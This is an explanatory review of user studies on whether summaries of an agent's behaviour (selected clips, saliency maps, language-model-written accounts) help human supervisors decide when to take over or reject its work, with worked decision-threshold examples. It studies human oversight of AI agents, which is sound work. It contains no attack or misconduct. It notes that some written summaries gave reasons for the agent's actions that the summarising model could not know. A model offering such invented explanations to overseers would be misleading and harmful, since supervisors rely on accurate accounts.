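# Testing whether explanations of an agent's behaviour help people decide when to intervene

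## What these studies test

An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions in an environment, and its supervisor must judge when to take over. Suppose the agent drives a simulated car on a four-lane highway. It drives well in three of the lanes, but in the leftmost lane it repeats a single action, such as accelerating, whatever the other cars do. The person supervising it has watched five clips of its earlier driving but does not know about this fault. The car is now moving left, and she must decide whether to take the wheel. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, built an agent with this fault to test whether better-chosen clips lead to better decisions.

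An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. If the agent drives a car, its policy covers every position and speed the car could meet, so a few clips show only a small part of its behaviour. Researchers use a behaviour summary, which is a selection or description of the agent's past actions, to show a person how the agent behaves. The summary may consist of clips or a written account of what an agent did on a website or in a body of code. An intervention is the person's decision to take over from the agent, override it, reject its work or stop it. User studies test whether the summary improves these decisions.

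### From summary to result

The clips make the drive safer only if they include the left lane and the driver notices what the car does there and expects it to happen again. She then has to take the wheel in time, leave it alone in the other lanes, and drive better than the car would have. The summary therefore affects the result through the person's understanding and the decision to intervene that follows from it.

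A study can take measurements at any point from the explanation to the person's decision, and the earlier points are easier to measure. Researchers can compute a summary score without participants by training a model on the clips in a summary of the agent's behaviour and testing how well it predicts the agent's actions elsewhere. To measure understanding, they can set a proxy task that stands in for the real decision, such as predicting the agent's next action. They can also measure explanation satisfaction, which is participants' own rating of how clear or helpful the explanation was. A decision outcome measures how good the person's choices were against a known right answer or a payoff. It is harder to obtain because someone has to know what the right choice was.

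In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) hypothesised that good and satisfying explanations give users a good mental model, or understanding, of the system, which leads to appropriate trust and good performance. There is evidence that each of these steps can fail.

What a viewer learns from a clip depends on how she generalises. She might assume that the agent will repeat what it did in the most similar situation, or she might infer its goal and use that to predict its next move. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) used computer models to stand in for these two kinds of viewer. In a simulator of HIV treatment, with nine test situations, a model predicted 67% or 78% of the agent's actions from a summary built for its own way of generalising, and 33% from a summary built for the other way.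 In a gridworld, where the agent moves between squares on a board, the figures were 78% and 100% for matched summaries and 22% and 11% for mismatched ones. A particular viewer may therefore learn very little from a summary that scores well. People also have their own biases. In a pilot by Menkes and colleagues, viewers who saw a collision in the clips gave it too much weight and neglected the car's speed and lane changes.

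People can also learn more from an explanation without liking it much more. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a study of summaries that show how several agents coordinate their tasks. Participants answered questions better with a new format than with the older one but rated it only slightly higher, so ratings alone would not have shown most of the benefit.

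An experiment on apartment prices found a more worrying gap between understanding a model and deciding when to correct it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate the sale prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some participants could see its workings. Those who saw the workings of the two-fact model were best at predicting its estimates, but they followed it no more closely than others did on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped. When the model badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see its workings corrected it *less* than those who could not. The same happened when the team repeated the experiment with lower prices. Too much information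 seems to have caused the problem, because the difference nearly disappeared in a later experiment that included a note pointing out odd apartments. A price model is not an agent, and participants could not take over control from it. Still, the result is evidence against treating skill at predicting a system as proof of skill at correcting it.

A sound decision to intervene may not make things safer immediately. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected recordings of people supervising driver-assistance systems on real roads. In 2,031 take-overs, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. The drivers may still have been right to take over, because braking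 takes a moment to work (where drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch) and nobody knows what the system would have done if left alone. This is a good reason to run experiments in simulators, where researchers can repeat the same scene with and without a take-over. Interventions should ultimately be judged by their outcomes, and in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They also note that explanations do not guarantee reliable intervention.

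*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded the steps at which people failed to find and fix defects in an agent's code. Its 36 participants worked with an agent that wrote short Python programs, and in 71 tasks the code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants looked beyond those checks in 65 of the tasks. Their extra checking addressed a risk specific to the task in 40 and turned up evidence of the defect in 35. They recognised the defect in 30 and repaired it in 26, and two more repairs came by other routes, for 28 in all. The largest drop, from 65 to 40, occurred because many of the extra checks did not address a relevant risk. An explanation that told people where to look might help at that step, though the study did not test one. The totals depend heavily on the defects chosen, since participants fixed one of them 8% of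 the time and another 75%. Participants' confidence gave little warning of a miss, as they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the misses.

### Four results of a decision, and a rule for making it

The highway driver can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | The agent would err | The agent would do well |
|---|---|---|
| **The person intervenes** | Justified intervention | Unnecessary intervention |
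| **The person does not intervene** | Missed intervention | Rightly leaving the agent alone |

When an agent hands over finished work, accepting a faulty result counts as a missed intervention, and rejecting a sound one counts as an unnecessary intervention. Many missed interventions come from over-reliance, the habit of accepting an agent's actions or answers when they are wrong.

Which of the two mistakes is worse depends on what each costs. Let p be the probability that the agent is about to err, C the cost of the error, and K the cost of intervening. Leaving the agent alone costs p × C on average, and intervening costs K for certain. So the person should intervene when

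p × C > K, or equivalently p > K / C.

If an error is four times as bad as an intervention, a supervisor should intervene once the probability of an error passes 25%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that no other threshold does as well, provided that the probabilities are accurate. They also prove that a constant bias in the estimated probability raises the expected loss, and that a larger bias raises it more. Their paper concerns language models that choose between acting and handing the decision to a human, but the same calculation applies to a supervisor deciding whether to intervene.

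Under this rule, a behaviour summary can change p but not C or K. Above all, it can show the driver that p differs from lane to lane. Suppose the car spends a quarter of its time in the left lane and always errs there, and that an error means a loss of 8 and taking over a loss of 4. A driver who knows only the overall failure rate of 25% never takes over, because that rate is below the threshold of 50%, and her average loss is 2 per stretch of road. A driver who knows about the left lane takes over only there, which reduces her average loss to 1.

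All this optimistically assumes that an intervention repairs the error and never does harm. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives a rule for less helpful interventions. Suppose intervening rescues a share r of the runs that would have failed and spoils a share d of those that would have succeeded. If a share p of all runs would fail, intervening every time rescues p × r of all runs and spoils (1 − p) × d, so it increases the number of successful runs only when p > d / (r + d). If r and d are equal, more than half of the runs must be headed for failure before intervening every time helps.

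Equally likely errors can also call for different responses. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, and an agent emailing the wrong person, which may not be. The supervisor needs to compare how things would go if she stepped in with how they would go if she did not, and an accurate estimate of the risk of failure gives her only part of that comparison.

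Neither more trust nor more intervention is a gain in itself. If an agent gets nine tasks in ten right, someone who approves everything it does will agree with it perfectly, may trust it highly, and will be right 90% of the time, but will miss every error. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of people who take advice from AI, warns that neither trust ratings nor rates of agreement show whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Repetition can make this worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper, describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve an agent's steps again and again stop paying attention to them.

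The opposite policy, stopping the agent at every turn, leaves no missed interventions and no useful agent either. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the point about tests of checking: a test that counts only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. The remedy comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they raise the alarm. Let H be the share of errors on which a person intervenes and F the share of sound actions on which she intervenes anyway. Her sensitivity is

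d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A supervisor with H = 84% and F = 16% has a d′ of about 2.0. Another with H = 98% and F = 50% catches nearly everything, interferes with half of the sound actions, and also has a d′ of about 2.0. She is no better at spotting errors than her colleague, only quicker to step in. An explanation that turned the first supervisor into the second would look splendid in a study that counted caught errors alone. It might even be worthwhile if errors were very expensive, but it would not have taught her to recognise them.

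Studies can also give misleading results when they make intervention effortless. *MILE* (2025), a paper on robots that learn from human corrections, models a person as stepping in when she expects the robot's action to be worse than her own by enough to justify the effort. If stepping in takes no effort, she may do it continually.

### One action or the whole policy

The clips in the highway example explain the agent in general, but many explanations are narrower. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) calls an explanation *local* if it describes why an agent chose a particular action in a particular situation. An example is a saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of the scene the agent attended to. A *global* explanation, such as a behaviour summary, describes the policy as a whole. Hoffman and colleagues match local explanations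 with the user question "What did it just do?" and global ones with "How does it work?"

An answer to the first question is of little use to a supervisor with seconds to act. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite a meta-analysis in which drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to resume control after their car asked them to, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Earlier warnings help only up to a point, since a driver may mistake a very early one for a false alarm. The person watching the highway car gets no such request and has to anticipate trouble herself. Menkes and colleagues doubt that she could take in an explanation of each situation as it arises and decide at once, so they give her the summary beforehand.

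Someone who reviews finished code, by contrast, has plenty of time to read why the agent made a particular change. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants had spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task when they recognised a hidden defect. Knowing the agent's general habits could still help such a reviewer decide where to spend that time.

### Terms for reading the experiments

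Researchers use *random assignment* to find out whether an explanation causes better decisions. Chance decides who sees which explanation, so the groups differ systematically only in what they saw. In the first apartment experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups saw a version of the model. The fifth was the *control group*, whose 252 people priced apartments without the model so that researchers could see how people did without it.

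That was a *between-participant* design, in which each person sees one version and researchers compare groups. In a *within-participant* design, each person sees several versions and researchers compare that person's results across them. This keeps differences between people, such as skill at the task, from distorting the comparison, but experience with one version can affect behaviour on the next. Such learning can be large. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants did two rounds of tasks and saw their results in between, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Researchers can vary the order of the versions from person to person so that learning doesn't favour one version.

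A *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanation made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range of plausible values for the true difference, computed by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. *Effect size* is how large the difference is, often measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much individuals vary. A Cohen's d of 0.5 means that two group averages are half a standard deviation apart.

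*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found that people routinely misread these numbers, even when they have advanced training. Two common mistakes are to take the p-value for the probability that there is no effect and to assume that a significant effect must be large. The first apartment experiment shows that a significant effect can be small. People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were more confident in its predictions than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box, with a p-value below 0.001, but the gap was a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, a Cohen's d of 0.23. In the near-identical second experiment, d fell to 0.07 and the difference was not significant. In neither experiment did the two groups differ significantly in how closely they followed the model on ordinary apartments.

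## Early tests: recognising, ranking and predicting an agent

Researchers developed behaviour summaries partly to help people decide when to rely on an agent, but the early user studies mostly used easier tasks. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) gave the example of a driver who can anticipate what a self-driving car will do and is therefore readier to take control where it drives badly. Its experiments, however, asked people which of two Pac-Man players was better. Proxy tasks like this can mislead, as later experiments have shown, but they are attractive because the correct answer is known. If researchers train one agent for longer than another and record both agents' scores, they know which one a participant should pick.

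### Choosing the better agent

The Pac-Man agents learnt by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Such an agent often keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of how much reward it will collect in future if it takes a particular action now and follows its usual policy afterwards. HIGHLIGHTS, the algorithm that Amir and Amir built to choose clips, uses these estimates to find the moments when the choice of action matters. It defines the importance of a situation s as the gap between the best and worst actions a:

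I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a).

Suppose Pac-Man stands next to a ghost, and the estimates are 900 further points for turning away and 100 for walking into it. The importance is the difference, 800. In an empty corridor where the two directions are worth 900 and 880, the importance is only 20, and a clip would teach a viewer very little.

The algorithm runs 50 simulated games and keeps the five most important situations. A new situation replaces the lowest-scoring of the five if it scores higher. Each clip lasts 40 steps and ends ten steps after the important moment, so the viewer sees what led up to it and what followed. However, the most important moments in a game may all look alike, and a viewer learns little more from five clips of Pac-Man escaping from a ghost than from one. Amir and Amir therefore wrote a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares each new situation with the most similar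 one in the summary and replaces that one only if the new situation is more important. A less important situation can then stay in the summary because it is unlike the others.

The importance score comes from the agent's own estimates, which is a significant weakness when people need to decide when to intervene. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may not identify the situations that people would consider important. If a driving agent has never learnt that one lane is dangerous, it may assign similar values to all its actions there. The algorithm would then leave out the scenes a supervisor most needs to see.

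Amir and Amir trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and these averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively. Participants saw summaries of two agents side by side, chose one to play on their behalf, and earned 10 cents for each correct choice. In the first experiment, 40 participants each made three choices with HIGHLIGHTS clips, three with clips drawn at random, and three with clips from the start of play. The odds of a correct choice (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with the random ones. Someone who would be right half the time with random clips would therefore be right about 70% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the 400-game agent with the 2,000-game agent.

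The opening clips misled participants most when they compared the least and most trained agents, which should have been the easiest comparison. Participants saw the best agent take risks early on, and some expected it to die soon. Here, watching an agent for a while before trusting it led people to the wrong agent.

The second experiment had 48 participants. When they compared the two weakest agents, their odds of choosing correctly were 4.2 times as high with the diverse clips as with the basic HIGHLIGHTS clips. The difference was not significant for the other two pairs. Participants again chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people cannot allow for what a short summary leaves out, because they do not know about it.

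Someone choosing between Pac-Man agents needs only an overall impression of each, whereas a supervisor needs to know where the agent fails. Even that overall impression can be hard to get from clips chosen separately for each agent. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents that behave alike at the important moments can produce similar summaries even when one is far better.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, tested whether viewers would do better with saliency maps laid over the clips. To draw the maps, they started from the value that the agent's neural network gives to an action and worked backwards through the network. Each step passes credit only to the input that contributed most, so nearly all of it ends up on a few parts of the screen. Participants saw either HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips or random clips, with or without the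 maps. They compared pairs of Pac-Man agents and also described an agent's strategy, which is a more direct test of understanding.

People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips did better on both tasks than people who saw random clips, and were more satisfied. Adding saliency maps did not significantly improve results in most cases, though there was some evidence that they helped people identify what information an agent relied on. Earlier studies had also found limited benefits from these maps. Huber and colleagues describe two in which the maps gave no clear advantage to people predicting a game-playing agent's actions. In studies of image classifiers, the maps helped, but participants predicted the classifier's decision correctly only about 60% of the time.

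### Predicting the next action

Prediction is closer to what a supervisor does, since she can hardly judge whether to step in without some idea of what the agent will do next. It also suggests another way to choose a summary: pick the examples from which a learner could best rebuild the whole policy. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* expresses this as a search for the set of examples T, of a fixed size, that maximises

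ρ(π̂(T, M), π*).

Here π* is the agent's real policy, M is a model of the person learning from the examples, π̂(T, M) is the policy this learner would reconstruct, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are. Menkes and colleagues later used this kind of score to choose clips for take-over decisions.

The best summary of an agent's behaviour depends on whether M infers the agent's goals or imitates its actions. To infer goals, M uses inverse reinforcement learning: it looks for rewards that would make the observed moves sensible, then works out what an agent seeking those rewards would do elsewhere. Suppose an agent walks around a red square to reach a blue one. A learner that infers goals may conclude that the agent seeks blue and avoids red, and predict its route from anywhere on the board. A learner that imitates can predict well only in places that resemble the example. The best examples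 for inferring goals are those that rule out rival explanations of the agent's goals, while the best examples for imitation are those that reduce errors in the situations the summary leaves out.

Computer learners did badly with summaries built for the other kind of learner, so the team ran an experiment to find out which kind people resemble. Each of the 147 participants saw one summary, built for one of the two learners, and predicted nine of the agent's actions in situations that the summary did not include. About half worked with the HIV treatment simulator, with the names of the disease and drugs disguised, and the rest worked with the gridworld.

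In the HIV task, 78% of participants described something like imitation, such as matching a patient's test results to the closest example. Only one described inferring a goal. Participants who saw the summary built for an imitator predicted 45% of the actions correctly, compared with 33% for those who saw the other summary (p < 0.001). Guessing among the four possible treatments would get 25% right.

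The gridworld results were less clear. 27% of participants described inferring goals and 15% described imitation, while the rest were too vague to classify. Accuracy was 38% with the imitator's summary and 37% with the goal-inferring learner's, compared with 20% for guessing among the five actions. The 20 people who reported inferring goals were right 66% of the time and the 11 who reported imitation only 27%, but participants were not assigned to these strategies, so the first group may simply have been better at the task. Some participants also used features that the agent ignored. One thought it was heading for the centre of the screen, despite being told that it navigated only by tile colour.

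So people do not all generalise in the same way, and the same people might well switch methods between tasks. They were also far less accurate than the computer learners given matching summaries. A summary that lets an algorithm rebuild most of a policy may leave a person wrong about more than half of the agent's moves.

Giving people the entire policy in a readable form can reduce the guesswork. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, did this for an agent in a maze, using decision trees in which a series of yes-or-no questions leads to an action. They compared complete explanations, which give the agent's action in every case, with contrastive ones, which describe only how the agent differs from a policy the person already knows. Participants first memorised the policy of a character called Alice, who moved up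 in one half of the maze and down in the other, and stayed put if blocked. Wherever the agent's policy matched Alice's, the contrastive tree just referred participants to hers.

This format might be easier because people often explain things to each other by contrast. The study recruited 87 people and excluded 36 who twice failed the practice questions, along with a few who had highly abnormal response times. The remaining participants each predicted eight actions. Most of their answers were right, so the main measure was response time. Complete explanations generally did better, on speed or on perceived difficulty, when they were no larger than the contrastive ones. When the contrastive tree was much smaller, there was no significant difference, apparently because looking up what Alice would do took as much effort as the smaller tree saved.

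Participants could see the complete tree, so they could find the right action by reading carefully and did not have to generalise from a few clips. Few real agents have a policy that fits into ten branches. Even in this small maze, about two in five recruits could not pass the practice questions.

### Recognising an agent's goal

People may also learn little about an agent's goal from its next move. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked people to work out what an agent was trying to achieve (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning). They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each rewarded for a different goal: collecting dots, eating energy pills and then hunting ghosts, surviving, or losing lives as fast as possible. The 100 participants saw a moment from a game with an explanation of the agent's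 decision and chose which of the four goals it was pursuing, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Each participant answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation. The first was a video from the agent's training showing what it had done after a similar moment. The second was a chart and text describing the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. The other two, a sentence stating the agent's next action and a saliency map, dealt only with the immediate decision.

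| Explanation | Correct goal | Ease of identifying the goal (1–5) | Understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Participants did clearly better than chance on all four goals only when they saw the video. Most of the reward chart's advantage came from the agent that tried to lose lives, which participants identified 50.5% of the time because it was the only one with negative expected rewards. They averaged about 30% on the other three goals. With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for every goal.

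Participants' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to their accuracy. They rated the next-action sentence almost as highly as the video, although they were right far less often with it, and they rated the reward chart lowest even though it came second in accuracy. Confidence was somewhat informative with the video, where participants were right in 31% of the answers they marked "unconfident" and 60% of those they marked "very confident". It was uninformative or even misleading with the next-action sentence, where participants were confident or very confident in over half of their answers but only about 28% of those were correct.

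A supervisor would most want to catch the agent that tried to lose lives. Even with the video, participants recognised it in only 45 of 100 answers, and in 21 they thought it was trying to survive. Confusion about the task may explain some of the low scores, since several participants said the survey or the explanations were unclear. Towers and colleagues also had no attention checks after the opening questions, and say they would add them in another study.

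If charts and maps are hard to interpret, a plain written account might be easier to understand. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2025), in *From Actions to Words*, built SySLLM, a system that writes such accounts. Hand-written rules turn each step of the agent's experience into a sentence about what it saw and did, and a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, condenses these sentences into a description of the policy. According to one summary, the agent followed the wall on its right and reacted only to nearby objects.

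The user study compared these texts with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos of three agents whose task was to fetch a key and unlock a door in a small grid. One agent had a wide view and usually succeeded, one could see only a few squares around it, and one acted at random. The 192 participants who remained after exclusions each watched two minutes of an agent's behaviour, then rated a written summary and a video summary of it. Most participants (75.5%) preferred the written summary.

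Participants then matched a summary to one of three short videos of different agents, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Half of the conditions used text for this task and half used video. Both groups beat chance for all three agents, but their accuracy did not differ significantly for any agent (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). People who read the text about the short-sighted agent were significantly more confident in their match, but not significantly more accurate.

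The study shows that a strong preference came with no detectable gain in recognising the agent, but it does not establish that text and video work equally well. The odds ratios for the three agents ranged from 0.58 to 1.39, and a ratio of 0.58 would lower a success rate of 90% to 84%. A difference of that size in either direction could have gone undetected.

Some of the text's appeal may also be misleading. One participant liked that it explained *why* the agent turned at seemingly random corners. But the language model had only a log of observations, actions and rewards, and no access to the network that chose the actions, so any reason it gave was a guess. Like a clip, a text can mislead by leaving things out, but it can also contain false statements. In the 2026 version of *From Actions to Words*, experts compared the summaries' claims with what they had seen in videos of the agents. The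 summaries averaged 0.84 for precision, with fully supported claims scored as 1 and partly supported ones as 0.5. All the experts rejected the claim that one agent frequently checked for walls.

### Asking people when they would take control

One of the earliest studies came closer to intervention than any of these. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, asked people outright whether they would take control. They start from the idea that an agent's action matters only in a few "critical" states. Where Q-values are available, a state counts as critical if

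max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t,

where t is a threshold that the researchers choose. This resembles the importance score in HIGHLIGHTS, but it compares the best action with the average one and not with the worst. Take a state with four actions worth 100, 100, 100 and 0. The gap between best and worst is 100, although only one foolish move would do any harm. The gap between best and average is 25. If the values are 100, 0, 0 and 0, that gap rises to 75, because now only one action will do.

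Huang and colleagues propose that a supervisor compare the states the agent treats as critical with her own judgement of which states are critical. If a situation seems critical to her and she has seen the agent handle a similar one well, she can let the agent act. If it seems critical to her and nothing like it appeared among the agent's critical states, she should take over, because the agent probably does not treat its choice of action there as important. This is a real rule for intervening, but it is hard to follow because she has to notice what was missing from a set of pictures and judge correctly what the agent would have included.

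In the first experiment, 72 people in six groups considered an agent that plays Pong, a simple table-tennis video game. Five groups saw sets of critical states, and four of these sets had a deliberate flaw. The sixth group read only that the agent won 95% of its games. Participants then said, for each of six scenes, whether they would take control. Most would take control only in the two scenes where the ball was about to reach the agent's paddle. But almost half of those who had seen the agent act correctly in similar scenes still said they would take over, which would have been unnecessary.

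People reacted most strongly to seeing a plainly wrong action. In two scenes, they were more likely to take over than people who had seen a flawless set (p = 0.05 and p < 0.01). When the flaw was a missing or needless critical state, the tendency to take over more often was weak (p = 0.11). This is discouraging for the proposed rule, which relies on people noticing what is missing. However, with about 12 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

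The second experiment used two simulated highway drivers, one trained for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. They crashed about equally often overall, but the less trained driver failed in some simple traffic scenes that the other could handle. Sixty people were split into three groups. One group saw each driver's critical states, another saw a one-minute drive by each, and the third saw randomly chosen states. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in a series of scenes. Those who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the less trained driver than from the other (p = 0.001). The other two groups did not distinguish significantly between the drivers.

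This is the best early evidence that a summary can shift willingness to intervene in the right direction, but the measure of success was lenient. It combined seven scenes and measured whether people trusted the better driver more, so someone who distrusted the worse driver equally in every scene would have done well. People who had seen critical states were also less inclined than the other groups to take over from *either* driver. That reluctance is an improvement when the agent would drive safely, but it is dangerous when the agent would fail, as the worse driver does in two of the seven scenes.

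The participants also answered questions about still pictures. The researchers had already chosen the moment, so nobody had to notice trouble developing or act before it was too late, and a wrong answer had no consequences. Nobody in these studies took control of a moving agent, and the studies do not show that a person who has seen a summary intervenes at the right time.

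## The driving study of when to take over

Menkes and colleagues came closer to the question a supervisor faces. They modelled mathematically what a person gains and loses by taking over from an agent, designed a method for choosing clips that should help people take over well, and asked 160 people in which of two driving scenes they would take over. The decision was still hypothetical, but to answer correctly, participants needed to know where on the road the agent drives badly, not just have a general impression of its skill.

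### The termination setting

The team adapted an earlier model of a person who loses patience with an agent. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, assumed that the agent's actions have costs for the person watching, that the agent cannot observe these costs, and that they add up. At each step, the person ends the run with probability

1 / (1 + e^(b − C)),

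where C is the total cost so far and b measures her tolerance. If b is 3, the probability is 12% when the total cost is 1, 50% when it is 3 and 88% when it is 5. After a termination the agent earns nothing more, so it collects more reward if it learns what she dislikes. To obtain real examples, the researchers asked five people to watch agents play a driving game and stop them in situations of "continual discomfort", a deliberately vague instruction. This produced 512 terminations.

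Menkes and colleagues treat the agent's policy as fixed, and the person has to learn about it. At every step she observes the situation and may take over. If she does, she incurs a penalty c and drives by her own policy for h steps, after which the agent resumes. Her policy is also fixed, so she can improve only her choice of when to take over.

Either driver may be flawed. The agent may have trained on too little data, or in a simulator that differs from the road, and the person may not see everything that matters. Both may also drive well by different standards, since it is hard to write a reward that captures everything a person wants from a ride.

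If the person knew both policies, the cost and how the traffic behaves, she could calculate the best moments to take over. Menkes and colleagues note that existing methods can solve this by treating the whole take-over as one long action, and they leave the details to future work. Written out, the rule is to take over in situation s when

R_h(s) − c + γ^h V(s_h) > r(s) + γ V(s_1).

On the left, R_h(s) is the reward she expects to collect in h steps at the wheel, and s_h is the situation in which she returns control. On the right, r(s) is the reward from the agent's next action, and s_1 is the situation that follows. V is the average future reward from a situation if she decides well from then on, and γ, a number just below 1, discounts later rewards.

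Suppose h is 5 and c is 1, and ignore discounting and whatever happens after the five steps. If the agent would earn 0.2 per step in the left lane and she would earn 0.7, taking over gains 2.5, or 1.5 after subtracting c. In a lane where the agent would earn 0.8 per step and she would still earn 0.7, taking over loses 0.5, or 1.5 including c. If h is 1, the gain in the left lane falls to 0.5, which is less than c, so taking over is worthwhile only if she uses that one step to leave the car in a better place.

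In the main study, the agent was faulty only in the leftmost lane, where it followed a crude policy built around a single action, either accelerating or slowing down. According to the simulator's documentation, hosted by Farama, a lane change is a separate action, so an agent that only accelerates stays in its lane. A driver who took over just long enough to move one lane to the right would return the car to a competent agent. To do this, she would need to know where the benefits of taking over outweigh the drawbacks, but not the whole policy.

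### Three scores for a set of clips

This is why Menkes and colleagues doubt that a summary should help viewers reconstruct the agent's entire policy. They give the example of a self-driving car that occasionally changes lanes for no reason on an empty road. This is imperfect driving, but it doesn't delay or endanger the passenger. Empty roads may be common in the data, and a summary aimed at the whole policy would still use some of its clips to show them.

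Simulations in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* support them. In the HIV treatment task, the imitating learner correctly predicted few of the agent's actions from one summary built for the goal-inferring learner, yet the treatment policy it learned did nearly as well as the agent's own. A learner can therefore mispredict many actions with little effect on the results.

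Menkes and colleagues proposed three summary scores. To compute each one, they record many of the agent's drives and set some aside. They then train models on the clips in a candidate summary and test the models on the drives they set aside.

The *variance ratio* is the average, over those drives, of

Var[Q̂(s, a)] / Var[Q(s, a)].

Q is a group of neural networks trained on all the recorded drives. Each network estimates the agent's Q-values, and the variance measures how much the networks disagree. Q̂ is a second group trained only on the clips in the summary. The researchers evaluate both groups at the start of each drive they set aside, and a lower value is better. They expect complicated situations to cause disagreement even among networks trained on every recorded drive, so a good summary should include such situations and reduce the disagreement in the second group.

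The division may work against this aim. Suppose the variances in heavy traffic are 6 for the clip-trained networks and 4 for the others, a ratio of 1.5. On an empty road they might be 0.5 and 0.1, a ratio of 5. The empty road would then add over three times as much to the score as heavy traffic, although what the car does there matters little. The clip-trained networks can also give similar outputs that are all wrong.

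The *value-reconstruction error* deals with that last problem by comparing the two groups' average estimates:

(mean Q(s, a) − mean Q̂(s, a))².

A lower score is again better. If the networks trained on all the data predict 8 points and the clip-trained ones predict 5, the situation adds 9 to the total before averaging, while a clip-trained prediction of 7 would add only 1. The score therefore penalises large mistakes more heavily than small ones, and it measures mistakes about how well things will go, which is close to what a supervisor needs to know. But the team trained the networks by deep Q-learning, which estimates an action's value on the assumption that the best-looking actions will follow it. An agent that keeps accelerating in the left lane will often do worse than this assumption implies, so the estimates might make the lane look safer than it is.

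The *likelihood score* ignores rewards and asks how well a model can predict what the agent does:

average of log P(a | s).

Here P(a | s) is the probability the model gives to the action the agent actually took, and higher scores are better. The model is XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and learns to predict actions from the clips alone. Menkes and colleagues thought this kind of imitation might resemble how a person uses clips. With five possible actions, a model that gives each one equal probability scores −1.61. A probability of 90% for the right action scores −0.11 and a probability of 1% scores −4.61, so one confident mistake lowers the score by more than forty good predictions combined.

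Only the likelihood score went into the main experiment, and it is a reconstruction score. It counts every recorded moment equally, so a needless lane change on an empty road counts as much as a failure to brake behind a lorry. This is the very aim that Menkes and colleagues argue against. A likelihood score can still favour clips of a dangerous fault, but only if the fault is common enough, as an invented example shows:

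| Summary | Probability given to the agent's action, left lane | Probability given to the agent's action, other lanes | Score if 10% of moments are in the left lane | Score if 5% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the left lane | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| Includes the left lane | 0.95 | 0.65 | −0.39 | −0.41 |

The summary that includes the faulty lane does slightly better than the alternative at 10% but worse at 5%, even though it is still the one a supervisor should see.

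Menkes and colleagues do not report how much time their car spent in the left lane. The simulator's default settings, listed on Farama's documentation page *Highway*, give the car up to 0.1 points for keeping right and up to 0.4 for speed, so the agent has only a weak incentive to avoid the left lane. If it also tended to stay there once it arrived, the fault may have been present in much of the recordings. A likelihood score would work well in that case but could fail with a rarer fault.

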